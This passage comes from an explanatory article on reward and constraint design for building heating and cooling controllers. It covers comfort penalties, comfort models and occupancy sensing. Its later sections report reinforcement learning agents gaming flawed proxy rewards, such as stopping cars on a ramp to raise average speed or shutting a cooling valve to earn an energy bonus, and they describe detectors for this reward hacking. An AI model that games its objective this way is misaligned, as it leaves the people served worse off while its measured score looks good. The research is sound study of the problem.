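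This works only if the penalty grows in proportion to the violation. Many controllers square the violation instead, as in the formula from Shi and Jones in the first section. Squaring avoids the sudden collapse, but the first tenth of a degree adds almost no penalty, so the controller always strays a little outside the band. In the invented house, with a penalty of 2 cents per squared degree per hour, it would settle a quarter of a degree below the band.

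The shadow price predicts a controller's behaviour only if the controller optimises its objective well, and the RL agent in the Indiana house apparently did not.

### A test on simulated office buildings

The clearest measurement of the effect comes from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference. Each entrant submits one policy to control the heating, cooling and ventilation of simulated buildings that the entrant has never seen. The organisers fixed the scoring weights for everyone at 0.6 for comfort, 0.2 for energy cost and 0.2 for carbon emissions (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026, *The Smart Buildings Challenge*). The comfort loss grows linearly up to five degrees outside the comfort band and quadratically beyond that, and zones with more people count for more. The simulator also keeps every air damper at least 10% open, so a policy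 can't save energy by shutting off the fresh air.

A perfect score is zero, meaning full comfort with no energy use. In one 30-day run, the organisers saw a score of zero at 95 of the 8,640 steps, always when the building was empty.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, built two MPC controllers for this competition that differ only in how they treat comfort. Every five minutes, both use a simple heat-balance model to predict each zone's next temperature under many possible actions. The hard version considers only actions that should keep every zone within its band and picks the cheapest. The soft version considers all actions and adds a penalty of $w$ for each degree a zone is predicted to be outside its band.

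Here $w$ is in watts per degree, so a weight of 10,000 makes one degree in one zone count as much as 10,000 watts. The weights are large mainly because the controller plans only one step ahead, and warming a zone by a degree within five minutes takes a lot of power.

Chen and colleagues ran both versions on the competition's 30 training scenarios (six buildings in each of five climates) and on 48 more buildings that they generated. The figures below are losses per step, in thousandths, so lower is better. The comfort column already includes the factor of 0.6, and the score is the sum of the other two columns.

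| Controller | Score, 30 training scenarios | Comfort | Energy and carbon | Score, 48 unseen buildings | Comfort | Energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Soft, weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Soft, weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 11.49 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Soft, weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 52.97 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
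| Soft, weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 630.9 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

On the training scenarios, cutting the weight on comfort from 100,000 to 10,000 makes almost no difference, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. At 3,000, energy and carbon fall by 3% and the comfort loss rises sixfold. At 1,000, the controller has practically stopped heating and cooling for comfort. The energy-and-carbon term drops from 8.32 to 4.64, which would look like a saving of more than 40% to someone who checked only the energy meter, but the comfort loss rises from 0.16 to 137.5.

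The shadow price follows from the step between 10,000 and 3,000. The weighted comfort loss rises by 0.88. Dividing by 0.6 removes the weight and gives a rise of 1.47 in the comfort loss itself. Energy and carbon fall by 0.22. Each unit of comfort given up therefore saves

$$\frac{0.22}{1.47} \approx 0.15$$

units of weighted cost. The competition's score charges 0.6 for that unit, about four times as much, so by this score the trade is a bad one.

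The estimate is an average over a wide interval. The same calculation between 3,000 and 1,000 gives a saving of about 0.015 per unit, partly because squaring makes large deviations count for more. The controller with the lowest weight therefore gave up a great deal of comfort for a very small saving.

#### Tuning on one set of buildings

An engineer who tuned the comfort weight on the training scenarios would choose 10,000, which scores slightly better there than the hard constraint. On the 48 unseen buildings, the same weight scores 3.9% worse than the hard constraint, and a weight of 3,000 scores 379% worse.

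The average loss of 3.9% was spread unevenly across buildings. The soft controller was more than 1% worse in only six of the 48 buildings. It did 11.6% worse in Phoenix and 4.9% worse in Minneapolis, and there was no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. The two controllers performed almost equally on the competition's own hidden test buildings. So the tuned weight usually transfers, but it leaves the occupants of a few buildings worse off, and nobody knows in advance which buildings those are. A much larger weight avoids the problem by behaving like a hard constraint.

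*Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that have to transfer between buildings, faces the same difficulty. It calls it "extremely challenging, if not impossible" to define the same trade-off across thousands of environments with one set of weights. It therefore divides each term by a typical value for the building, so that energy and discomfort have similar sizes everywhere. The shadow price still varies, because it also depends on how leaky the building is and how hard its equipment is working that day.

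### How much the algorithm matters

Comparisons between MPC and RL usually handle comfort differently in each method, so a difference in energy use could come from the method or from how it handles comfort. Liebeskind and colleagues separated these effects in a simulated house in Brussels with a family of five, a heat pump and heated floors. They ran MPC and two RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at twelve comfort weights from 0.02 to 2, along with a hard version of each method. The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods.

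| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing feedback controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, soft, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, soft, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, soft, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At the largest comfort weight, the three soft controllers differ by at most 2% in energy use. Switching from the soft to the hard formulation raises energy use by 7% for MPC, 30% for DDPG and 33% for SAC. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the weight and the formulation affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does.

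That conclusion needs qualification. The algorithm matters a good deal when the limits are strict, since the hard SAC controller uses 22% more energy than the hard MPC. At low weights, different algorithms can also give quite different results with the same weight, though each algorithm has some weight that gives nearly the same combination of energy and comfort. The study covers only one house and uses perfect weather forecasts.

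The lowest weights produce the collapse predicted from the invented house. The controller minimizes its objective by leaving the heating off, which leads to 2,390 degree-hours of violation in two weeks, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort band. Most of the change in energy use happens at weights between about 0.05 and 0.4. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a published weight means little unless the reader knows where it lies relative to this range.

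They also measured how the energy needed to avoid each degree-hour of discomfort rises as the comfort requirement gets stricter. In a 192 m² house, avoiding one degree-hour takes roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh in the range where the weight matters most. Going from the largest weight to the hard version takes about 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided with MPC and about 75 with DDPG, though the DDPG figure partly reflects imperfect learning. A resident might gladly use the energy needed to avoid the first degree-hours but not the last few.

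A controller can sometimes improve comfort without using more energy. The hard MPC used 8% less energy than the existing feedback controller and had less than a tenth of its comfort violations. The feedback controller had no forecast of when the family would be home, so it started heating too late, and half of its violations occurred in the two hours after the comfort band changed.

### Alternatives to a fixed weight

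With a hard constraint, nobody has to choose a weight. Engineers can also enforce a limit outside the agent. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a design that treats indoor air quality this way, so the building gets ventilation whatever the policy has learned.

A hard constraint can fail to protect comfort when the controller predicts temperatures inaccurately. Chen and colleagues' hard controller still had a comfort loss of 0.59 on the unseen buildings, because its limits apply to predicted temperatures. A hard constraint also doesn't keep a house away from the bottom of the band in winter.

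RL often can't use this method directly, because many learned policies go straight from observation to action without comparing predicted results. A *Lagrangian* method keeps the penalty but adjusts the weight during training. After each round it updates the weight $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - c_{\max})$$

where $\bar c$ is the average violation in that round, $c_{\max}$ is the violation the designer tolerates, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The designer also sets upper and lower limits for $\lambda$. In Chen and colleagues' version, $\eta$ is 20 and the tolerated loss is 0.0003. An average loss of 0.0103 would therefore raise the weight by 0.2, and the weight would keep rising until the policy learned to do better. The method controls the average, so a warm week can make up for a freezing night.

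The weight didn't settle at the shadow price in either study, though in principle it should. Liebeskind and colleagues set the tolerated violation to zero. Since violations can't be negative, the weight could only rise, and it hit its upper limit of 100 in all ten runs. The roughly 30% extra energy that their hard RL controllers used therefore depends on that arbitrary limit. In Chen and colleagues' long runs, the weight climbed to 50 and 61 because the loss fell below the tolerated level only when the simulated building was almost empty. The designer no longer picks the weight, but choosing the tolerance, step size and upper limit has much the same effect.

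*Projection* corrects the agent's actions instead of its reward. The policy proposes an airflow and an amount of heat for a zone. A model predicts which combinations will keep the zone within its comfort band, and the system replaces the proposal with the nearest of these. If the model is accurate, the zone stays comfortable even when the agent is untrained.

Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, under a fixed weight, a Lagrangian weight and projection. They tested the policies on the first seven days of four held-out scenarios. Each cell gives the total loss and, in brackets, the comfort part, again in thousandths per step.

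| Training steps | Fixed weight | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1,200,000 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3,000,000 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection keeps comfort good from the start. The Lagrangian policy begins with about 150 times as much comfort loss, but later achieves the lowest total. Those early losses are harmless in a simulator, but they would have made people in an occupied building uncomfortable.

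After about 1.3 million steps, the projected policy starts to use more energy and emit more carbon, which raises the bill but doesn't affect temperatures. Chen and colleagues haven't found the cause, but they suggest that the training may credit the action the policy proposed even though the building received a different one.

The fixed weight did badly throughout, even though it was the competition's value of 0.6, about four times the shadow price. A policy that fully optimised this reward would have kept the zones comfortable. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the learning signal was too weak, because all the zones in a building share one reward, which a single cold room barely changes. As in the Indiana house, a designer who raises the weight because rooms are cold may be fixing the wrong problem.

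These results come from two or three training runs per method, so the exact ranking is uncertain. All the learned policies did much worse than plain optimisation with the hard MPC. On the competition's public leaderboard, where lower is better, the hard MPC scored 0.012, the Lagrangian policy 0.035, the projected policy 0.050 and the fixed-weight policy 0.059.

#### A budget for discomfort

Shi and Jones let the user set the discomfort directly, as a budget $\alpha$ for the average violation allowed per 15-minute step. An $\alpha$ of 0.02 degree-hours per step, for example, means an average of 0.08 °C outside the band. After each step, the controller compares the actual violation with the budget. If the violation is below the budget, the controller widens the permitted temperature range, by up to 1 °C in the simulations. If it is above the budget, the controller removes the extra room and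 keeps a safety margin inside the band.

In a simulated house similar to the one in Brussels, budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 produced average violations of 0.0198 and 0.0496. When Shi and Jones varied an ordinary slack weight instead, the violation changed unevenly with the weight and differed more from run to run. They also tested the method in an occupied Swiss home for three six-day periods, and average violations stayed near or below the budget.

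Allowing more discomfort saved little extra energy. With the tightest budget, 0.005, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the house's default controller and had 36.2% less comfort violation. Loosening the budget tenfold raised the energy saving by only 3.8 percentage points, to 35.7%, so most of the saving came from better control.

A resident can understand a budget in degree-hours more easily than a weight of 10,000 watts per degree. But the controller can save energy by using whatever budget remains, so it tends to use all of it. One long cold evening can also go unnoticed in the average, because a few large violations can add up to the same number of degree-hours as many small ones.

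### When a soft constraint is the better choice

If comfort is worth less than its shadow price, meeting the requirement exactly is wasteful. Somebody who pays their own bill may prefer one night in a cool house to paying for the backup heater. A controller with a soft constraint and the right weight on comfort will make that trade, but one with a hard constraint can't.

Chen and colleagues showed this by rescoring their 30 training runs with lower weights on comfort. With a comfort weight of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the hard constraint still does as well as the best soft one. At 0.06, the soft controller with a weight of 3,000 beats the hard constraint by 1.8%, and at 0.006, the soft controller with a weight of 1,000 wins by 28%.

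The controllers and the building temperatures are the same in all of these comparisons. The controller that wins by 28% abandoned comfort, and under the competition's own weights it scores almost 17 times worse than the hard constraint. Whether a soft constraint is better therefore depends on how comfort is valued and by whom. A landlord who pays for the heating could set a low weight and correctly report that the controller was optimal. Finding the weight that residents would choose requires learning it from them, which is a separate problem.

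There are also practical reasons to use a penalty. Some requirements, such as one about the average over a season, can't be translated into a set of allowed actions with any model. And sometimes a requirement can't be met. If a house is at 15 °C on a freezing morning and the comfort band starts at 20 °C, no action will bring it into the band within the next few minutes. A controller that uses a penalty keeps reducing the violation for as long as that is worth the energy.

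A hard controller has no permitted action in this situation, so its designer has to add a fallback rule. Chen and colleagues' MPC first makes the violation as small as possible and then minimises cost, which amounts to putting an infinite weight on comfort. If no action meets the requirement, their projection layer instead lets the policy's own action through unchanged, so the protection disappears when the zone is furthest from comfortable.

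Liebeskind and colleagues constantly faced the same problem, because their test periods could begin outside the band and the house had no cooling. They implemented "hard" limits as very large weights, 1,000 for MPC and up to 100 for RL, and every hard controller still sometimes broke the limits. In practice, hard and soft limits often differ only in the size of the weight, and the fallback rule is as much a part of the objective as the limit is.

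### Energy as reward, comfort as constraint

Engineers at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane used a reinforcement learning agent to control two working cooling systems. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent's reward was the negative of the energy the cooling plant used. Comfort and equipment safety were constraints and were not part of the reward.

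The team had considered soft constraints, which penalize violations instead of forbidding them. These would have suited the problem because small violations were acceptable, but the team found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". Building managers could say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they couldn't easily assign it a penalty, and they struggled to list every limit in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on actions, such as the range of water temperatures the agent could request, and 24 on sensor readings.

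Every five minutes, the agent generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the constraints on actions. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use for each combination, along with the readings that had limits. The agent then discarded any combination whose predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks, would break a limit. Usually it chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain option to learn from the result.

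For three months at each site, the agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found that the agent saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. They report that comfort stayed the same, based on the agent keeping within the managers' limits about as often as the old controller did. This is weaker evidence than asking the people in the buildings.

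The constraints needed repeated fixes. Sometimes they conflicted and left the agent no permitted action, so control went back to the rule-based controller. This is safer than letting an unchecked action through, because the rule-based controller had a known record. At other times the engineers noticed the rule-based controller doing things that the agent's constraints forbade, and worked with Trane to relax those constraints. The managers' judgement therefore still shaped the trade-off between energy and comfort, through where the constraints were set instead of through a weight.

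The agent also learned to work right up to those limits. One constraint capped the temperature of the chilled water supply at 45 °F (about 7 °C). A sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit applied, so the agent set the chiller to 47 °F and the supply pipe read exactly 45 °F. This saved energy without breaking any rule. If the supply sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have delivered water warmer than the managers allowed while still satisfying every recorded constraint.

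## What comfort measures and sensors miss

A controller's comfort penalty can stay at zero all winter while somebody in the building is cold, because the controller has no direct measure of what that person feels. It relies instead on a comfort model, or just a fixed temperature range, applied to sensor readings. An occupancy flag determines whether the result counts, and a penalty formula turns it into a number that the agent can weigh against energy. Every step loses information, and no weight or constraint can recover it, because both apply only to the final number.

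### Predicting how warm people feel

The most widely used comfort model is the *predicted mean vote* (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mainly students. Four of its six inputs describe the room: air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two are a person's clothing and physical activity. From these, the model estimates whether the body is gaining or losing heat, and predicts the average vote of a group on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A second formula converts this vote into a predicted percentage of dissatisfied people:

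$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,e^{-0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 - 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2}$$

The result is 5% at a vote of 0 and 26% at −1 or +1.

Suppose two people are in different rooms where the thermostat reads 20 °C, the humidity is 50% and the air is almost still. The first does light desk work in winter clothes, and the walls are also at 20 °C. PMV is about −0.3, with 7% of people predicted to be dissatisfied in those conditions. The second sits reading beside a cold window, which lowers the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces to 18 °C. Her body produces a sixth less heat than the first person's, and her clothes insulate 30% less. Her PMV is about −1.9, with 70% predicted to be dissatisfied. A controller that receives only the thermostat reading can't distinguish the two rooms.

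PMV captures differences that a thermostat misses, but it predicts individual votes badly. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared it with 56,771 votes from field studies around the world. PMV predicted the correct vote on the seven-point scale 34% of the time, and 25% of the time in homes. Its average error was about one point. When it predicted "cold", it was right only 7% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Roughly two in five of the votes were "neutral", so always predicting "neutral" would have been right more often than PMV.

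Cheung and colleagues also built a model that used air temperature alone. It was right 43% of the time, more often than PMV, but it treated every temperature from 18 to 30 °C as neutral, so it hardly beats always answering "neutral" either.

PMV also mispredicted the average vote of a group, which is what Fanger designed it to predict. At a predicted vote of −2, the line that Cheung and colleagues fitted gives an average vote of about −0.7. Some of the error may come from the inputs, since researchers have to estimate clothing and activity, and the study couldn't separate this from faults in the model. The distinction hardly matters for a heating agent, because nobody tells it what the residents are wearing.

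PMV both overestimates and underestimates discomfort. Where it predicted that people would feel cool or cold, about three quarters of them found the temperature acceptable, so a controller that relied on PMV would waste energy on heating. Where it predicted "neutral", about a quarter found the temperature unacceptable, compared with 5% in Fanger's formula. The controller would record those people as perfectly comfortable.

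Even a perfect forecast of how warm people feel wouldn't be enough to determine what they want. In tropical, arid and continental climates, people who felt slightly cool were the least likely to complain.

### Models of one person

A *personal comfort model* learns from one person's answers instead of a group average. Kim, Zhou and Schiavon (2018), in *Personal comfort models*, predicted office workers' preferences from how they used heated and cooled chairs rather than from surveys alone. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) reports that personal models have an accuracy advantage over PMV of more than 30–50%. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) cites a comparison on one dataset in which personal models were right 70.1% of the time and PMV 56.1%.

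These comparisons leave out a simpler method, which is to always predict a person's most common answer. Most people want no change most of the time. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed six months of votes from 20 people in Singapore on whether they would prefer to be warmer, cooler or neither. The median accuracy was 74% for personal models and 51% for PMV. The simpler method scored 70%.

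A personal model's high accuracy can mean little. Of one participant's 231 answers, 225 were "no change", two were "warmer" and four were "cooler". The model was right 97% of the time but missed all six moments when the person wanted a change, which were the only times a heating controller needed to act.

Personal models do better than chance. On a score that counts the three possible answers equally, Hirsch and colleagues found a median of 0.51 for personal models, against 0.39 for random guesses that matched each person's usual mix of answers. Liu and Schiavon, in *Personal thermal comfort models with wearable sensors*, report a median accuracy of 71% after 200 votes, but a median Cohen's kappa of only 21%, where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance would have given an accuracy of about 63%.

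The scarcity of complaints becomes more serious once an agent optimises against the model. Hirsch and colleagues used random forests, which sort conditions by thresholds and therefore treat every temperature below the lowest threshold alike. If the coldest evening in the records was 19 °C and the person didn't complain, the model will predict "no change" at 14 °C too. An energy-saving agent has a reason to let the room get that cold, and its comfort term will stay at zero if it does, which is another case of extremal Goodhart.

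More votes would help, but collecting them is a burden. Participants in *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment* each answered more than 1,080 smartwatch surveys. Researchers often cite an estimate from Kim's study that 60 votes per person are enough, but Hirsch and colleagues found that accuracy hadn't settled even for the people with the most data. In their own four-week study of 72 people, each person gave the rarest of the three answers only about seven times on average. They also tested models that pool data from similar people, which should need fewer votes per person, but these did no better than simple guessing rules.

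### One air temperature for a whole room

Many recent controllers use a fixed temperature band instead of a comfort model. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* uses a band of 20 to 26 °C in all eight simulated houses, explaining that PMV needs sensors that the testbed doesn't have. *SINERGYM* (2024), a widely used simulator for training such agents, also uses a fixed band by default. With such a band, both people in the example above count as perfectly comfortable at 20 °C.

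The eight-house study also certifies one of its policies as safe. It uses simulated data to estimate that temperatures could stray, in one step, just under 1 °C from the nearest recorded case. The centre of the band is 3 °C from either edge, so the study reports a safety margin of about 2 °C. Certification required retraining the policy with 99% of the weight on comfort. The certificate covers only air temperature in a simulation, so the woman by the cold window could have a predicted vote of −1.9 all evening without violating it.

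An average temperature can hide rooms that are too hot or too cold. If a sensor measures the mixed air returning from two rooms, one at 17 °C and one at 23 °C, it reads a comfortable 20 °C. Averages can also hide errors in a simulator. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) describes sbsim, a simulator calibrated against a real office building. After a day, its temperatures had drifted from the real ones by 0.56 °C on average, but the simulated building was too cold around the outside walls and, on the first floor at least, too warm in the middle. An agent trained in this simulator would learn to overheat some desks and underheat others.

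### People the occupancy flag misses

Heating an empty office wastes energy, so many comfort terms count only occupied rooms. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, give the reward that sbsim uses:

$$r = 0.2\,C_1 - 0.4\,C_2 - 0.4\,C_3$$

Here $C_1$ is comfort, which runs from −1 to 0. Energy cost $C_2$ and carbon emissions $C_3$ each run from 0 to 1. $C_1$ is zero when every occupied zone is within its temperature band, and also whenever the building counts as unoccupied, whatever the temperature.

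Suppose a few people stay late on a winter evening. Keeping them warm raises $C_2$ and $C_3$ by 0.05 each, and leaving them cold would make $C_1$ equal to −0.5. The agent then gets these rewards for each five-minute step:

| | Flag reads "occupied" | Flag reads "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the building | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Leave it cold | −0.10 | 0 |

When the occupancy flag registers the people present, the agent gains more from heating than it loses. If the flag misses them, the agent gets a perfect comfort score for that hour even if they are cold, and it gains 0.48 an hour by not heating.

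A flag that works some of the time has the same effect as a lower comfort weight. Buildings warm up slowly, so the agent often has to decide before it knows what the flag will read. If the flag detects the late workers on a fraction $q$ of evenings, the expected penalty for leaving them cold is $0.10q$, and heating is the better choice for the agent only if $q$ is above 0.4. The comfort weight is nominally 0.2 for everyone, but it is effectively 0.06 for a person the flag detects three times in ten.

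The errors may also affect some people more than others. Motion detectors tend to miss people who sit still, who also produce less body heat, so the occupancy flag is most likely to miss those who feel the cold most. Heating an empty room shows up on the energy bill, but there is no sign that the system has missed someone unless that person complains.

An occupancy flag can also give an agent an incentive to let a room get cold, because the comfort penalty stops if the cold drives people out. An agent trained in a real office could learn to exploit this, but Li and Zhang's agent couldn't have if, as seems to be the case, the random arrivals and departures in the simulator don't depend on temperature.

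Li and Zhang did not test their controllers in conditions where saving money meant sacrificing comfort. They simulated a mild July day in California, when even the lowest heating settings kept every zone within its comfort band. None of the controllers violated the comfort limits, and daily costs ranged from \$41.27 with the existing schedule down to about \$35.50. Li and Zhang expect different results in a colder climate.

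The reward has another weakness that appears only in the cold. Because $C_1$ can't fall below −1, the penalty for letting everyone freeze is at most 0.2 per step, while the penalty for running the equipment at full capacity can reach 0.8. The competition reward from Goldfeder and colleagues has no such cap. It weights zones by occupancy, so failing to count one person among ten reduces a zone's weight by a tenth, but failing to count someone who is alone reduces it to zero.

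### The closed valve

An energy term can undermine comfort even if the sensors work perfectly. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built an agent that controls cooling in hotels by opening and closing valves for chilled water. Every five minutes it chooses a valve opening $a_t$ between 0 and 100%, and its reward is

$$R_t = w_c C + w_e E_r - c_s \frac{|a_t - a_{t-1}|}{\Delta_{\max}} - w_v \frac{a_t}{100}$$

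The comfort score $C$ is 0 while the temperature is within 0.5 °C of its target and falls to −1 at 2 °C away. The last two terms charge for moving the valve and for keeping it open. The energy score $E_r$ compares energy use $E$ with a target $T$:

$$E_r = \begin{cases} -\alpha (E - T) & \text{if } E \ge T \\ \beta (T - E) & \text{if } E < T \end{cases}$$

A positive $\beta$ gives the agent a bonus for saving energy. A closed valve uses the least energy, so it earns the largest bonus at every step it stays closed, while the comfort score never falls below −1. The weights are 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy. If energy is measured so that the target is 1 and a closed valve uses none, closing the valve adds $0.6\beta$ to the reward and subtracts at most 0.4. With any $\beta$ above two thirds, the agent therefore scores higher by keeping the valve shut than by keeping the rooms comfortable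 on exactly the target amount of energy. Ali and colleagues call this a degenerate optimum.

The proposed fix is to set $\beta$ to zero, so that using less than the target earns no reward. Closing the valve then incurs a penalty of 0.4, while meeting the target in comfort incurs only the small penalty for an open valve.

This removes the bonus but doesn't guarantee comfort, because going over the target still lowers the agent's reward. In the same units, with $\alpha$ at its usual value of 1.5, each unit above the target lowers it by 0.9. If keeping people comfortable on a hot day takes more than about 1.44 times the target, the agent again earns more by closing the valve. That could happen often, since the target is the 5th percentile of energy use while the equipment is running, so ordinary operation exceeds it nearly all the time. The exact threshold depends on how the system scales its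 energy readings. For the small units in individual rooms, the designers avoided the problem by leaving energy use out of the reward.

The cap on the comfort penalty also kept the agent from distinguishing between large temperature errors. In one set of simulated training runs, temperatures were more than 2 °C off target in 11 to 51% of steps. Beyond that point the penalty stopped increasing, so the agent got no signal that being 3 °C off was better than being 5 °C off.

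All of this evidence comes from the reward's arithmetic and from simulation. Since September 2026 the agent has made recommendations for 104 units in a working hotel, but the system only logs them without carrying them out. Ali and colleagues say they haven't yet established any effect on comfort or energy use in a real building. The trial did expose a gap in the records used to build the simulator, which didn't include whether the fans in the rooms were running. In 23% of readings from the live hotel the fans were off, and an open valve does little to cool a room when its fan is off.

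### What better measurement can repair

Some of these losses are easy to fix. A sensor for surface temperatures would detect the cold window, and a second occupancy sensor would catch some of the people the first one misses. Designers can remove the cap on a comfort penalty without buying hardware. Extra sensors also let designers add neglected goals to the objective. *Exploring Deep Reinforcement Learning for Holistic Smart Building Control* (2023) combines a term for PMV with terms for light and carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide term would stop an agent from saving energy by letting the air go stale. But carbon dioxide is itself a proxy for air quality. It comes mainly from people breathing, so its level is a poor guide to paint fumes or smoke from a frying pan.

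Better measurement doesn't resolve disagreement between occupants. One participant in the Singapore data answered "cooler" 97% of the time, and another answered "no change" 97% of the time. If they shared a room, somebody would have to decide whose comfort counts for more, even with perfect models of both.

A comfort vote doesn't show what a person would choose. A resident who answers "warmer" may still prefer a cool room to a higher bill, and the survey doesn't measure that preference. Overrides provide some evidence about such choices, but an agent has to interpret them.

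Residents also have preferences that no sensor measures. Someone may keep the bedroom cold because they like sleeping under a heavy blanket, or want the heating off during a phone call because the fan is noisy. Adding a sensor can itself violate a preference. A camera in the bedroom would fix most errors in the occupancy flag, but some residents don't want to be watched at home, and the comfort term doesn't account for that.

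## What happens when the optimiser gets stronger

The closed hotel valve harms guests only if the agent learns in training to keep it shut. A weak agent may never discover that this raises its proxy score, while a stronger agent searches more policies and is more likely to. But a stronger agent is also better at whatever the proxy measures correctly, so users could end up better or worse off. The experiments that test this directly use simulated traffic, medicine and games, where researchers can strengthen the agent and keep the proxy the same.

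### Nine proxies and agents of different sizes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed proxies in four simulators, which covered road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a "true" reward that the agents never received. They mainly varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. In some cases they instead varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the accuracy of their observations.

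Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this sudden change a *phase transition*. An engineer who extrapolated from tests of a few small agents would not have predicted it.

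The COVID agent is an example of such a switch. Each day it could tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions on a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. Its proxy included health and the economy but not political consequences. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest, but a public-health official might well prefer the larger agent.

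Greater capability sometimes helped. In the video game, where the player flies a plane along a river, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's own score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

The count of five also depends on how one measures strength. Another proxy for the same game gave too little weight to smooth flying. Pan and colleagues list it as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

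### Average speed and journey time

In the best-known case, cars join a busy highway from a ramp. The agent sets the acceleration of a few cars and observes only those cars and their immediate neighbours. A standard model of human driving controls the other cars. People want short journeys, but the proxy objective measures average speed instead of journey time.

Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose. But the average journey took much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

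An invented example shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose there are nineteen cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the last car merges, all twenty travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays put, the other nineteen travel at 25 and the average is 23.75, because the stopped car only adds a zero. Over one kilometre, each of the nineteen drivers saves about five seconds. Once the twentieth has waited two and a half minutes, the total journey time is already longer than if everyone had merged. Average speed doesn't reflect this growing delay, because a car's speed can't fall below zero however long it waits. The capped comfort penalties in the last section had the same weakness, since they stopped growing as the room got colder.

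Pan and colleagues also limited how finely the agent could adjust its acceleration. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. This matters for physical systems, where engineers routinely upgrade sensors and actuators without revisiting the objective.

Someone who can't observe the true reward might still notice that the agent behaves strangely. Pan and colleagues tested this with simple detectors that tried to flag problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a *trusted policy*, one that people had checked. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. In the average-speed case, the three detectors they reported scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, though each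 task had only 10 to 23 policies.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports better results from a combination of six detectors. On expert-labelled episodes, 78% of the combination's alarms were correct, and it caught 82% of the hacking. But some of the detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which an operator usually can't measure. The study also doesn't vary how capable the agents are, so it doesn't show whether detection gets harder as they improve.

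### Insulin and the choice of true reward

In the insulin simulator, an agent treats a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it reads the last four hours of glucose levels and doses, then decides how much insulin to give. In Pan and colleagues' version, the proxy is a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment for a patient who struggles to pay for it.

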